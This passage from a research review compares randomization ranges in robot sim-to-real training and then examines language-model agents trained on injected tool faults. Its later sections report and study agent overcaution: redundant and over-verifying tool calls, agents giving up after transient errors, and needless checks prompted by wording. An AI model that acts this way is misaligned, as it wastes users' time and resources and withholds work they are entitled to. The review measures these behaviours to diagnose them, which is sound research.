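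The general policy's mean speed was about 10% lower than the fastest specialist's on each drone. It also passed a fifth fewer gates on the 3-inch drone, but equally many on the 5-inch drone. This single network could fly both drones, whereas in simulation even specialists trained with ±30% randomization crashed in practically every flight on the other drone.

The specialists trained without randomization earned the highest rewards in simulation but failed on the real course. Among the policies that worked, simulation exaggerated the loss in reward from wider randomization. When Ferede and colleagues replayed the flights in the simulator, the ±10% specialists outscored the ±30% specialists by about 17 reward points on the 3-inch drone and 21 on the 5-inch one. In the real flights, the differences were only 6 and 9 points, because the ±10% specialists lost more reward in the move from simulation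 to real flight.

On the 5-inch drone, the general policy flew faster than the ±30% specialist, although its ranges had to cover two very different machines, so width alone doesn't explain the table. This may be because the specialist's training scaled each motor's coefficients separately, and so included badly lopsided drones, while the general scheme kept the four motors within about 7 or 8% of a common value for a drone like the 5-inch model. The choice of what to randomize may therefore matter as much as the width of the ranges.

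A humanoid robot performed worse when the randomization ranges were either narrower or wider than a well-chosen set. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of ranges on TOCABI, a robot 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg, and measured how far its forward speed strayed from the commanded speed.

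| Ranges | Friction and link mass, relative to default | Motor torque constant | Delay | Forward-speed error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | Up to 5 ms | 0.3452 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | Up to 10 ms | 0.2013 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | Up to 15 ms | 0.2651 m/s |

The error was about 32% higher with the wide ranges than with the reference ranges, and 71% higher with the narrow ones. For most parameters the wide and narrow ranges are equally far from the reference, so too little variation did more harm than too much. Sideways and turning movements hardly differed between the settings.

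These errors probably come from simulation, since the reference figure is identical to the one Cha and colleagues report for a test in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator from the one they trained in. The narrow policy therefore faced a mismatch between training and test physics even under nominal conditions. Cha and colleagues had also adjusted the reference ranges to balance robustness against nominal accuracy, which helps explain why those ranges did best under nominal conditions. The comparison between wide and narrow ranges is more informative, because neither had this advantage.

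Cha and colleagues then replaced most of the parameter ranges with random joint torques. At the start of each episode, they drew random weights for a small neural network, which applied up to 50 Nm of extra torque depending on the robot's state. Policies trained this way gained robustness without losing accuracy. Their forward-speed error was only 0.1337 m/s, and in a test with parameters beyond the usual ranges, 98.4% of their runs succeeded, compared with 89.5% for standard randomization.

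The new method also left half of the training simulations undisturbed, which Cha and colleagues consider necessary for learning a proper gait. An older method that applies random forces to half of the simulations had a forward-speed error of 0.1449 m/s, also better than standard randomization, but it was less robust in the test with wider parameters. These results fit the idea that including undisturbed simulations in training preserves ordinary performance, but they don't prove it, because the methods also used different kinds of disturbances.

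### Policies that never learned the task

Some of the best-known evidence against wide ranges comes from policies that never learned the task. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet drawer while varying the cabinet's sideways position. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the arm learned to open the drawer. As they raised the standard deviation towards 10 cm, the arm still reached for the handle but didn't open the drawer. When they varied the position along all three axes, the arm didn't even learn to reach the handle if the standard deviation was above 2 cm.

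In another task, an arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. Chebotar and colleagues tried a wide distribution of peg sizes, rope properties and box sizes, and found that many of the resulting tasks had no solution because the peg was too large for the hole or the rope too short.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, found an even clearer failure when they trained an arm to push a box with an unknown centre of mass. They randomized 17 parameters, including the box's mass, the friction of the surface and the damping of the arm's joints. Policies trained on the full ranges from the start succeeded in none of 30 attempts on the real robot, while policies trained with no randomization succeeded in four. None of the ten training runs on the full ranges produced useful behaviour.

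Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, examined how to sample within a range. In a simulated moon landing, the main engine's strength varied between 8 and 20, with a default of 13. Policies trained uniformly on the whole range could not handle the weakest engines. A policy trained only on strengths of 8 to 11 did better across the range, including at strengths it was not trained on.

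This result favours exaggeration, at least in that task. Every policy met the standard for a solved landing at engine strengths above 12, so training only on weak engines did no visible harm to performance under ordinary conditions. However, a policy could meet that standard and still perform slightly worse, for example by using more fuel.

Uniform sampling also made results unreliable. On a simulated pushing task, the policy lost good behaviour it had learned earlier in training. On a reaching task with eight random parameters, its performance varied greatly. Mehta and colleagues instead trained a second program to pick the simulator settings in which the agent's behaviour differed most from its behaviour in a reference simulator. They tested both methods on small real arms, with 125 attempts per method in each test condition. Training on the chosen settings gave average results similar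 to or better than those from uniform sampling, with less spread.

### Four causes of the same loss

A policy that does worse after wide training may still be the best policy for the mixture of conditions it was trained on. Different conditions can call for different actions, and if the policy has to act before it can find out which condition it is in, the best compromise gives up some performance in each. The theory of checking describes this case, and a designer can reduce the loss only by changing the mixture.

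Wide ranges can also include tasks that no policy can solve. These tasks use up training time and may move the policy away from behaviour that works on other tasks, and removing them has no downside.

The problem may instead be optimization. A policy that does well across the whole range may exist, but training fails to find it in the time available. A longer run, a better order of tasks or a different reward might succeed without narrowing the range.

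Finally, the policy may be unable to tell which condition it is in, even though the evidence is available. A controller that receives only the current observation cannot detect that its last ten commands all took effect late. Adding memory or another sensor could remove the loss in performance. Any loss that remains once the policy uses all the available evidence is a justified compromise between the conditions.

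The drawer experiment looks like a failure of optimization. The arm received the handle's position as an input, so it had the information it needed to locate the cabinet. Most of the cabinet positions were probably solvable too, since Chebotar and colleagues later taught the arm to open cabinets 15 and 22 cm from the original position. But training stopped after 200 rounds, and a policy could collect most of the reward by reaching the handle without opening the drawer. Chebotar and colleagues call this behaviour conservative, but an arm that never opens the drawer hasn't traded performance for safety.

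The moon-landing task supports the same conclusion. A single policy trained on weak engines handled the whole range, so the conditions did not force a compromise, and the policy did not need the engine's strength as an input. Uniform training had failed to find such a policy even though one existed. The first experiments by Mehta and colleagues failed for a different reason. Their range of engine strengths went down to 6, and landing is almost impossible below about 8. Their program for choosing difficult settings concentrated on those cases and produced useless policies, and they then narrowed the range.

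In a more direct test to separate the causes, Ferede and colleagues gave the general drone policy its recent states or actions as extra inputs, and in other runs the true parameters of the simulated drone. A policy given the true parameters does not need to compromise between different drones and could in principle match the specialists. Yet none of the added inputs clearly improved performance. Missing information about the conditions was therefore not the only obstacle, and the network probably failed to learn how to use the information. They suggest that longer training, other settings or a different way of presenting the parameters might help.

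The slower trot on Laikago and the loss of speed among the drone specialists are the best candidates for a real compromise, because those policies learned their tasks and worked on real machines. But their controllers had no memory, so the experiments can't separate an unavoidable compromise from missing information. The robot studies firmly support the claim that randomizing too widely can reduce performance, but they give much weaker support to the theory's explanation that the policy has learned the right behaviour for the wrong mixture.

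### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

The strongest counter-evidence comes from training that widens the range gradually. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used automatic domain randomization to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. As Tiboni and colleagues describe it, the method starts with almost no variation and tests the policy at the edges of the current range. An edge moves outwards if the policy does well enough there, and moves back if performance falls too low. The policy also had a memory, from which it could infer the conditions it was in. Akkaya and colleagues found that growing the range this way worked better than training on a fixed wide range.

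Tiboni and colleagues built a related method and compared it with their own version of OpenAI's. Let ν be the distribution of training conditions, H(ν) its entropy (a measure of how spread out it is) and G the policy's success rate on conditions drawn from it. Their method seeks

maximum H(ν), subject to G ≥ α

where α is a success floor that the designer chooses. After each batch of training episodes, the method spreads the distribution as far as the floor permits, with a limit on how much it may change in one step. If success has already fallen below the floor, it first looks for a nearby distribution on which the policy does better.

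On the real box-pushing task, this method succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, the version of OpenAI's method succeeded in eight, and the fixed wide range never succeeded. In simulated tasks, gradual widening also beat the fixed range in cases where it ended up training on the same full distribution. All the policies received the same short history of states and actions, so the order of training made the difference in those cases. This is the clearest evidence that some of the harm blamed on wide ranges comes from optimization.

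Both methods of gradual widening rely only on successes and failures in simulation, so the range stops growing at the limit of the policy's competence, which may not match the limits of real conditions. The range may stop short of a real condition that is hard to master, and it will grow to include unrealistic conditions that are easy. In one of the simulated tasks that Tiboni and colleagues used, a cart balances a pole while gravity varies between 2.39 and 17.21 m/s². A policy that copes with the whole range will keep training on all of it, although gravity is close to 9.8 m/s² everywhere on Earth.

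Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the limit with a cart that has to hold its position on a slope but whose motor is too weak beyond a certain angle. If slopes are sampled uniformly and the policy succeeds on every solvable one, a success-rate floor of 0.5 would let the range grow to twice the solvable width, because half of the attempts may fail. A floor of 0.9 would let it grow only about 11% beyond the solvable width. The floor therefore also controls how much training goes to impossible tasks.

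Tiboni and colleagues compared floors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on three simulated walking and running tasks. Policies trained with a floor of 0.5 generalized better over the widest range than those trained with 0.9. The 0.9 floor had kept training too narrow, and the policies probably overfitted to the few conditions they saw.

That comparison counts success across the whole range and weights every condition equally, so it favours broad training. It doesn't measure how much a low floor reduces performance under ordinary conditions. Tiboni and colleagues set the pass mark at roughly 80% of what a policy trained without randomization scores on the default simulator, so a policy could lose nearly a fifth of its ordinary performance and still pass every time. When they varied the pass mark on the one-legged hopping task, the method widened the range until performance had dropped about as far as each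 mark allowed. The policies were still conservative, but the designer could control how conservative by setting the pass mark.

Chebotar and colleagues used real data to avoid this problem. They began with a modest distribution. In each round, they ran the policy three times on the real robot and adjusted the simulator's parameters until simulated runs resembled the real ones. After two rounds, the arm put the swinging peg into the hole in 90% of 20 trials. Another arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials after one round. Because their method moves the training distribution towards reality, the distribution doesn't have to be wide enough to include reality by chance.

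### Robots that infer their conditions

A robot can often recognize its conditions from how it moves. In the box-pushing task, a light touch makes the box begin to turn, which shows where its centre of mass lies. Tiboni and colleagues describe their policy touching the box and then quickly shifting the gripper to push from a better place. A policy that adapts this way can train on many centres of mass without learning one average push for all of them.

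Some designs use a separate network for this inference. Ferede and colleagues cite work on quadcopters in which one network estimates a compact description of the drone and passes it to a second network that controls the motors. Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, used the same two-part design for legged robots. This design lets a controller train on varied conditions and still respond to the ones it is in. Cha and colleagues do something similar in their humanoid, where a recurrent network condenses recent observations and is also trained to reconstruct quantities that the real robot cannot measure directly, such as its exact speed and the forces acting on it.

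Memory helps only if the policy learns to use it in training. Tiboni and colleagues tested a related training method with and without a short history and found that the history sometimes made learning worse. The history was particularly effective when they also gave the true simulator parameters to the critic, a second network that estimates how well the policy is doing and is needed only in training. Even policies that received the true parameters directly sometimes did poorly in conditions outside their training distribution. The humanoid's controller had a memory, but wide ranges still reduced its accuracy. The guarantees of Chen, Hu and colleagues for policies with memory assume ideal learning, which these robots did not achieve.

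Training also has to include the relevant kind of variation. Cha and colleagues made the humanoid's joints springy, which their standard randomization had never done. Policies trained with that randomization could walk with ordinary joints but fell or made no headway with springy ones. Their new method had not simulated springy joints either, but it had disturbed the joints in more varied ways, and its policies still averaged 0.36 m/s when commanded to go 0.8 m/s. Wider ranges of mass and friction would not have covered this case, since neither parameter makes a joint springy.

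### From friction to failing tools

Several of these lessons should apply to language-model agents. Training under severe conditions from the start can prevent an agent from learning at all, and increasing the severity gradually can avoid this. A schedule that adjusts the fault rate based only on the agent's success will not arrive at the rate seen in deployment. Varying the wrong conditions is also a poor substitute for varying the right ones, so an agent trained on thousands of timeouts may be no better at spotting a stale stock level.

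A robot can learn nothing useful from a peg that is too large for its hole, but a tool-using agent can learn from a task it cannot complete. In Bench2Robust's fully blocked scenarios, the agent can still end well by handing the task over. It learns something useful from such an episode only if the reward credits the handover as well as completed tasks.

The greatest difference between floor friction and a tool's failure probability is that friction acts on every step, while the failure probability describes how often a separate event occurs. Most calls to a good tool reveal very little about that probability. Ten successful calls in a row are only about 1.5 times as likely from a tool that fails 1% of the time as from one that fails 5% of the time (0.99¹⁰ against 0.95¹⁰), but about 150 times as likely as from one that fails 40% of the time. An agent could therefore learn quickly that it has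 left a training environment with very frequent faults, but would need much longer to distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one. These figures apply only to faults that the agent can see.

Widening a fault-rate range also affects the average differently from widening a friction range. The humanoid's wide friction range, from 0.4 to 1.6 times the default, has the same midpoint as its narrow one. A fault rate cannot fall below zero, so widening its range from 0–2% to 0–40% raises the average from 1% to 20% under uniform sampling. In the checking example, this average determined whether an agent without memory should check.

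The nearest robotic equivalent of an injected fault is a sudden push, which happens at a particular moment and requires the robot to recover. Cha and colleagues pushed their simulated humanoid every four seconds, with the same maximum strength, under both the narrow and the wide ranges. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of varying the robot's physical properties more widely, but not the effect of more frequent pushes, which would correspond to a higher injected fault rate.

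## Experiments that train language-model agents on tool failures

Wu and colleagues directly tested how fault frequency affects tool-using agents by changing the fault rate in training and keeping everything else the same. NoisyAgent, Bench2Robust and AgentRobustBench also trained agents under disturbed conditions and then tested them on clean tasks, so all four projects give some idea of how much such training reduces performance when the tools work.

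Two of the causes that apply to robots could also lower a fault-trained agent's score on clean tasks. The faults may keep the model from learning the skill (failed learning), or the model may learn a policy suited to unreliable tools (learned caution). Tests with faulty tools help distinguish the two causes. When tools fail often, a cautious agent should beat a copy trained without faults, but an agent that failed to learn should not.

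An agent's success rate on fault-free tasks may also not reveal needless checks, because an agent that checks every result may still finish the task. Those checks appear only in counts of calls, steps or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

### Raising the fault rate

Wu and colleagues first trained a model with three billion parameters to imitate successful example runs. They then trained several copies by reinforcement learning, with tools that failed on 0 to 10% of calls, and tested each copy on 1,000 trip requests with working tools. Success changed little at training fault rates up to 5%. At 10%, success and all the component scores dropped clearly, and training was slower and more erratic.

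Elsewhere in the same paper, the same model, trained with the same reward but no injected faults, improved from 12.2% success after imitation to 48.2% after reinforcement learning. Most of the model's skill therefore came from reinforcement learning, the stage that the faults disturbed.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop at 10% to faults that stop the agent from completing tasks, leaving it fewer successes to learn from. Their reward scheme makes this plausible. A plan earns one point for obeying every common-sense rule, one for meeting every constraint the user set, and a third for doing both. A plan with no hotel or an invented one breaks a common-sense rule, so if a fault blocks the hotel search and the agent doesn't retry, the plan can earn at most one of the three points.

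A rough calculation shows how quickly faults could make successes disappear. If the model starts with a 12.2% chance of success on every task, makes ten calls per task and never recovers from a fault, about 35% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success with working tools, 55% at a 5% fault rate and 71% at a 10% rate. The real losses were probably smaller, because a retry would usually have worked and failed plans can still differ in partial credit. The calculation also doesn't explain why success held steady at a 5% fault rate but fell at 10%.

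Another experiment in the paper, which involved no faults, supports the explanation. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of the 3B model entirely on hard trip requests and another on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones, using a different reward that moved from partial credit to credit for success only. The copy trained on hard requests succeeded on 25.9% of the test tasks, compared with 49.9% for the other, and got much worse at following basic common-sense rules. Its tools had always worked, so learned distrust of tools doesn't explain these results. Wu and colleagues again blame a shortage of successful rollouts.

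The model is also unlikely to have distrusted tool outputs in the fault experiment, because the system prompt tells it to treat them as "authoritative and complete". That instruction may have made recovery harder, since the injected message described the tool as unavailable even though the next call would probably have worked.

However, Wu and colleagues tested the copies only with working tools and didn't report how often they checked or retried. Lost reward is a reasonable explanation, but it still needs a direct test. The stable results up to 5% also don't show that the copies behaved the same way. Each task allowed up to 60 calls, and the reward didn't penalize extra ones, so a copy trained at 5% could have made many more calls than the copy trained without faults and still matched its success.

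### Noise in every rollout

In the NoisyAgent experiments, Chen and colleagues measured each version of their agent with and without noise, a test that Wu and colleagues left out. The NoisyAgent experiments used an 8B model and food-delivery tasks from VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services. The table gives the average success over four attempts at each task.

| Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
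|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| Clean rollouts only | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in every rollout | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| Hybrid training, fixed noise difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Hybrid training, rising noise difficulty | 22.25% | 21.50% |

Training on clean rollouts raised success on clean tasks by 7.5 points, while training with noise in every rollout raised it by only one point. The noise-trained agent also did slightly worse than the clean-trained agent on noisy tasks, which suggests that it failed to learn rather than that it traded ordinary performance for robustness.

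The scores imply 100 tasks, and so 400 attempts per version of the agent in each condition. On noisy tasks, the agent trained without noise succeeded 64 times and the agent trained with noise in every rollout succeeded 53 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent with the full hybrid training succeeded 86 times under the same noise, so the model could have learned a much better policy for noisy conditions than it did when every rollout had noise.

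NoisyAgent normally increases noise based on the gap between clean and noisy success. That gap can't be measured when every rollout is noisy, so this version must have differed in its schedule as well as its mixture. The schedule probably mattered less, because hybrid training with fixed difficulty still reached 21.50% on clean tasks and 20.00% on noisy ones.

It is less clear why learning failed. Lost reward may have contributed, because the training discards any group in which all rollouts succeed or all fail. But the untrained model did only two points worse on noisy tasks than on clean ones, so noise that severe would not have removed most of its successes, though the training noise may have been harsher than the test noise. Misleading tool results could also have made sensible actions fail, teaching the model to avoid them. The noise also included vague and contradictory user requests,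 so tool faults may not have been the main cause.

A model can still learn when every training example is disturbed. For AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 4,000 clean examples in ToolRL, an existing training recipe, with disturbed ones. Some contained typing errors or rephrased requests, some added decoy tools, and some gave tools misleading names or descriptions. They call the result ToolRL-DR, for domain randomization. On 199 clean tasks, the model trained only on disturbed examples scored 64.3%, the original ToolRL model scored 63.8%, and a model trained on roughly half of each scored 65.8%.

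These scores correspond to 128, 127 and 131 correct answers. Each has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so a loss of several points could have gone undetected, but a collapse like the one on the delivery tasks is unlikely. The ToolRL-DR tasks needed only a single turn, and the reward depended on choosing the right tool and arguments. The right answer was still available in a disturbed example, so the model could still earn the reward. Whether the model can keep earning informative rewards seems to matter more than whether it ever sees undisturbed examples.

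### Clean success after hybrid training

Chen and colleagues found that NoisyAgent training did not reduce success on clean tasks when it included clean rollouts. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm on clean rollouts only, using two model sizes and six types of task. The noise-trained agent scored 0.5 to 3.0 points higher on clean tasks in all 12 comparisons. On noisy tasks, it scored 1.25 to 7 points higher.

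The consistency is encouraging, but the results for each model size appear to come from one pair of trained agents, so an unusually good training run could have raised all six. The one-point gain on clean delivery tasks is four extra successes in 400 attempts. The paper's main text describes training on synthetic tasks, but its appendix names the two test benchmarks as the source of the training tasks. If the appendix is correct, the scores may overstate how well the agents would handle new tasks, although this would affect both sides of the comparison. The results are good evidence that mild, gradually increasing noise does not greatly reduce success on clean tasks, and weaker evidence that noise improves it.

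For Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues used a much higher rate, injecting faults into 40% of calls in half of the rollouts. They also penalized long episodes and repeated calls. On 402 customer-service tasks unseen in training, their 4B model's success rate was 64.3% before training and 64.5% after it when all tools worked. When tools failed and the agent had only the standard tools, its success rate rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. The model was tested without the recovery hints it had received in training, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory.

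Chen and colleagues also trained an 8B model to see whether the result would repeat. Its score fell from 58.3% to 56.8% on clean tasks and rose from 33.3% to 37.4% on tasks with faults. Learned caution would produce this pattern, but the drop on clean tasks amounts to about six tasks out of 402, too few to distinguish from chance. Each model was also trained only once. The five evaluation runs of the 4B model show how much scores vary when the same trained agent repeats the test, but not how much the result would change if the agent were trained again.

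The clean result for the 4B model is also easier to achieve than it looks, because training barely affected clean success in any version. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes the training tasks, a model trained with a standard recipe and no hints scored 64.9%, and the untrained model scored 65.3%. On TravelPlanner, by contrast, reinforcement learning roughly quadrupled success. Bench2Robust therefore shows that an agent can keep a skill it already has while training at a 40% fault rate with clean rollouts mixed in. It is much weaker evidence on whether an agent could learn a new skill under those conditions.

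Chen and colleagues also tested the trained 4B model at lower fault rates, this time with the hints, and compared it with the untrained model without hints.

| Calls with an injected fault | Untrained, no hints | Trained, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 56.0% |
| 10% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| 5% | 53.2% | 62.2% |

The trained model's advantage shrinks from 22 points at the 40% fault rate used in training to nine at a 5% rate. With no faults, the untrained model scores 64.3% and the trained one 63.9%. If training at 40% had seriously hurt performance with mostly reliable tools, the trained model should have fallen behind somewhere in this range, unless the hints offset the harm. They may have offset a good deal of it, since hints alone raised the untrained model's success by nearly 17 points at the 40% rate. Chen and colleagues don't separate the effects of hints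 and training at the lower rates.

Success on clean tasks stayed stable, which also makes a widespread habit of giving up unlikely, because handing over a solvable task counts as a failure. During training, the share of episodes that the 4B model handed to a person rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after impossible tasks entered the schedule. This rise doesn't indicate excess caution, because impossible tasks made up 10% of scenarios in one phase and 25% in the next, and correct handovers of those tasks could account for all of it.

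### Calls, steps and tokens with working tools

On clean retail tasks, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 6.7 tool calls per task for the 8B NoisyAgent, 7.4 for the clean-trained agent and 7.1 for the untrained model. With noise, the averages were 11.4, 13.7 and 13.9 respectively. An agent that had learned to repeat calls or look everything up twice should have made more calls than the clean-trained agent, but NoisyAgent made fewer in both conditions.

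On clean tasks, NoisyAgent's output averaged 3,923 tokens, about twice the clean-trained agent's 1,982. Its reasoning, which Chen and colleagues counted separately, was only about 4% longer. In total, it generated about 24% more text but made about 9% fewer tool calls. Whether that saves money depends on the prices of the tools and the model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer messages are clearer and so reduce the need for further calls. Some of the extra text could instead be another form of caution, such as asking the user to confirm a fact that the database has already supplied, which adds text but no tool call. The call counts also include both checks and other calls, so an agent that wasted fewer searches could check more often and still make fewer calls overall.

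NoisyAgent's successes also suggest that it was not reluctant to act. It succeeded in 23 noisy tasks that the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the decisive action. In one example, it found both orders that a customer wanted to return, then started recommending desk lamps. NoisyAgent processed both returns. But Chen and colleagues made this comparison only with the untrained model, and training without noise might have fixed the same problem.

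For Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues report the following averages for the 4B model on clean tasks.

| Version | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no hints | 11.9 | 88,000 |
| Untrained, with hints | 12.2 | 103,000 |
| Trained, with hints | 12.3 | 105,000 |

Most of the increase appears as soon as the untrained model receives the hints. These are instructions to confirm every required field before an irreversible action and to check for errors after a tool changes something. Training at the 40% fault rate added only about 2% to the token count and 0.1 steps. This is evidence that the training doesn't greatly increase checking, at least in a model that already has written instructions to check.

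Chen and colleagues do not report the corresponding counts for the trained model without hints, which would be the most informative. An agent already following instructions to check has fewer additional checks it could make, so the hints could hide a habit of extra checking. The counts also come from a single evaluation run.

### Behaviour after an error

To look more closely at what agents do when a call fails, Zhou and colleagues ran each of the 199 tasks with each of six types of runtime error, for 1,194 tests. The first call always failed, and they scored the agent's next response. The table compares the original ToolRL model with the version trained only on disturbed examples. Its counts are calculated from the failure totals and percentages in the paper.

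| Response after the error | Clean training | Disturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong tool call | 428 | 462 |
| No tool call | 380 | 240 |

Disturbed training made the agent much less likely to give up. After errors, it made 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones. The share of calls that were correct rose from about 47% to 52%, so the extra calls were not simply careless. Wrong calls had no consequences in this test, but 34 more of them in a payment system might do serious harm.

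Every error in these tests was transient, so giving up was never the right response. The tests therefore can't show whether the agent would also keep calling a service that had failed permanently. They also can't show whether it repeats calls that have already succeeded, because scoring stopped after one recovery attempt.

Zhou and colleagues left runtime errors out of the training examples to see whether practice with other disturbances would carry over to them, and to some extent it did. An increase in retries is therefore not enough to show that an agent has learned to expect frequent faults, since this agent had no injected fault rate to learn from.

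Zhou and colleagues also tested a 3B model trained on 4,000 clean examples by supervised learning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. It scored 59.8% on clean tasks but only about 2% after a runtime error, compared with about 32% after an error for the model trained by reinforcement learning on clean tasks. A model trained only to copy runs without errors may not learn how to respond when a call fails.

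One remedy is to include recoveries in the training examples, as Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2025) do in *PALADIN*. According to Chen and colleagues, PALADIN trains on runs with injected failures and annotated recoveries, and also retrieves relevant examples for the agent. The injected failures include timeouts, server errors and wrong facts. Training on annotated recoveries should avoid the problem of lost reward, since the model doesn't have to discover a recovery before it can learn from one. It could still teach excess caution if failures are much more common in the examples than in real use, or if the annotated recoveries include checks that a reliable tool would not need.

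Reinforcement learning can also produce extreme repetition. In an early version of the Bench2Robust training, more than 80% of the agent's behaviour became repetitive within 25 to 30 rounds, and training collapsed. Chen and colleagues prevented this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The collapse was a failure of training, although the repeated calls might look as if the agent had learned to retry too much. A policy that repeated itself so heavily would have performed poorly even with 40% of calls failing.

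### What each experiment measured

In the table below, the Bench2Robust row compares the trained agent with the same model before training, so the difference includes the effects of reinforcement learning in general. The other rows compare agents trained with and without disturbances.

| Experiment | Disturbance in training | Clean share of training | Clean success | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
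| Wu and colleagues, 3B | Faults on 0–10% of calls | No separate clean rollouts | Little change up to 5%, clear drop at 10% | None |
| NoisyAgent, 8B, hybrid | Noise in up to half of rollouts | At least half | 22.25%, against 21.25% with clean training | On clean retail tasks, 6.7 calls against 7.4, and twice the output tokens |
| NoisyAgent, 8B, all noisy | Noise in every rollout | None | 14.75%, against 21.25% with clean training | None |
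| Bench2Robust, 4B | Faults on 40% of calls in injected rollouts | Half | 64.5%, against 64.3% before training | Steps and tokens, only with hints |
| Bench2Robust, 8B | As for the 4B model | Half | 56.8%, against 58.3% before training | None |
| ToolRL-DR, 3B | Disturbed text and tool lists in every example, no runtime faults | None | 64.3%, against 63.8% with clean training | No call after an error in 20% of tests, against 32% |

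Only two rows, NoisyAgent and TravelPlanner, show a clear drop in success on clean tasks. The NoisyAgent result is consistent with failed learning, and the TravelPlanner result probably is too. None of the experiments demonstrates learned caution. But the best counts of behaviour come from agents that had clean rollouts in training, and most of the agents trained without clean rollouts have no counts for clean tasks. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

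### A design that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train copies of one base model at several fault rates, such as 0, 1, 5, 10 and 40%, and then test every copy at every rate. The copies should have the same tasks, reward and number of training rounds, and no recovery hints. If the copies learn caution, each should outperform the others at fault rates near the one it was trained at. The copy trained at 40% should score lower than the copy trained at 0% when tools work, and higher when they often fail. If high fault rates prevent learning, the copy trained at 40% should do badly even at 40%.

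Another copy could test Wu and colleagues' lost-reward explanation. It would train with working tools, but the experimenter would randomly discard as many of its useful groups of rollouts as the fault-trained copy loses. If this copy does as badly on clean tasks as the fault-trained one, a shortage of informative rewards is enough to explain the drop. If it does much better, the faults must have changed what the model learned as well as how much it learned.

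Longer training would also help distinguish slow learning from learned caution. A deficit from slow learning should shrink with more training, while learned caution should persist, and might even grow, as the policy gets closer to the best one for its training conditions. The two problems can occur together, so the deficit might shrink at first but never disappear.

To detect needless checks, the experimenter can log whether each tool result was correct and whether the agent later repeated the call, checked the result or replaced it with one from another tool. Every copy of the agent should receive the same penalty per call during training. The experimenter should also compare the copies separately on tasks that both completed, since an agent that gives up early makes few calls and would otherwise appear efficient.

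An experiment would need several training runs at each fault rate. A loss of 1.5 points, like the one in the 8B Bench2Robust model, isn't evidence for either explanation until we know how much scores differ between models trained the same way.

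## Do current agents trust their tools too little or too much?

Developers of commercial models rarely publish how often tools failed during training, so outside researchers cannot compare a model with a copy trained at a different fault rate. They can only measure how existing models treat tool results. Recent measurements show both too much trust and too little, sometimes in the same model.

### Four measures

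An agent trusts its tools too much if it accepts wrong results, and too little if it rejects correct ones, repeats calls that already succeeded, or runs checks that could not change its decision.

A check is useful only if at least one of its possible results would change what the agent does. If an agent would place the same order whatever a second price lookup returned, the lookup is useless, even when the tool is unreliable. To measure a check's value, researchers need the probability of each result and the loss from each action, which they usually know only in scenarios they wrote themselves.

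Repeated calls are easier to count, but some are sensible, such as rereading a file after editing it. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for defects in how coding agents work, therefore counts a step as a duplicate only when the agent repeats a very similar call and nothing substantive has changed in between.

Evaluations have to measure both how often an agent rejects correct tool results and how often it accepts wrong ones, because an agent could score perfectly on either measure alone by accepting or rejecting every result.

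### Redundant calls

Agents make many unnecessary tool calls. For *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge labelled every call a nine-billion-parameter model made on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search. The judge classed 61.0% of the calls as removable, and 68.0% in a separate set of 221 runs. Some of these calls were over-verification, meaning the agent confirmed a fact again after it had enough information to finish. Others were irrelevant searches, requests split into several calls and plain repeats, so excess checking accounts for only part of the 61%. A judge who sees the whole run also knows which searches led nowhere, which the agent could not know in advance.

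Overlapping results are even weaker evidence of distrust. In *TraceLite* (2026), 41.75% of the tool results that GPT-5.6-Luna received while fixing software bugs shared text with another result in the same run. Different operations can return the same text. An agent that searches a file, opens it and then runs a comparison will see some lines three times, even if it trusted every result.

Forgetting may explain other repeats. *MEMTRACK* (2025) tests agents that must follow a project across several workplace platforms, and about 20% of their calls were redundant. One agent based on GPT-5 listed all unread messages on its 11th call and again on its 23rd. Another run fetched the same ticket on the 8th and 25th calls. Such repeats tended to come after a gap of three or more turns, which suggests that the agents had lost track of what they read, since an agent that doubted the first answer would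 more likely ask again at once.

Redundant steps are not a reliable sign of poor work. *AgentLens* (2026) sorts successful runs of software agents by quality, and redundant steps appeared in 57.2% of the runs it classes as ideal but only 24.6% of the lucky ones. Blind retries were about as common in ideal runs (44.5%) as in lucky ones (39.3%), but where they occurred, they wasted an average of 2.7 steps in ideal runs and 11.4 in lucky ones.

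The clearest evidence of needless checking comes from *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), which analyses 4,644 runs. Runs with heavy redundant verification made 2.5 times as many tool calls as clean runs and took three times as long, but succeeded no more often. Prompting the agent for maximum certainty added about 1.75 calls after it had already succeeded, mostly repeated tests, again with no gain. The wording of a request can therefore cause over-verification without any change in the model's training.

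In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that language models fear exceptions, the errors a program raises when something goes wrong. This well-known complaint about overcautious code is only an anecdote, without a count of needless error handling. Such code also differs from distrust of a tool, because a model writes error handling for a program that will run later, under conditions the model cannot inspect.

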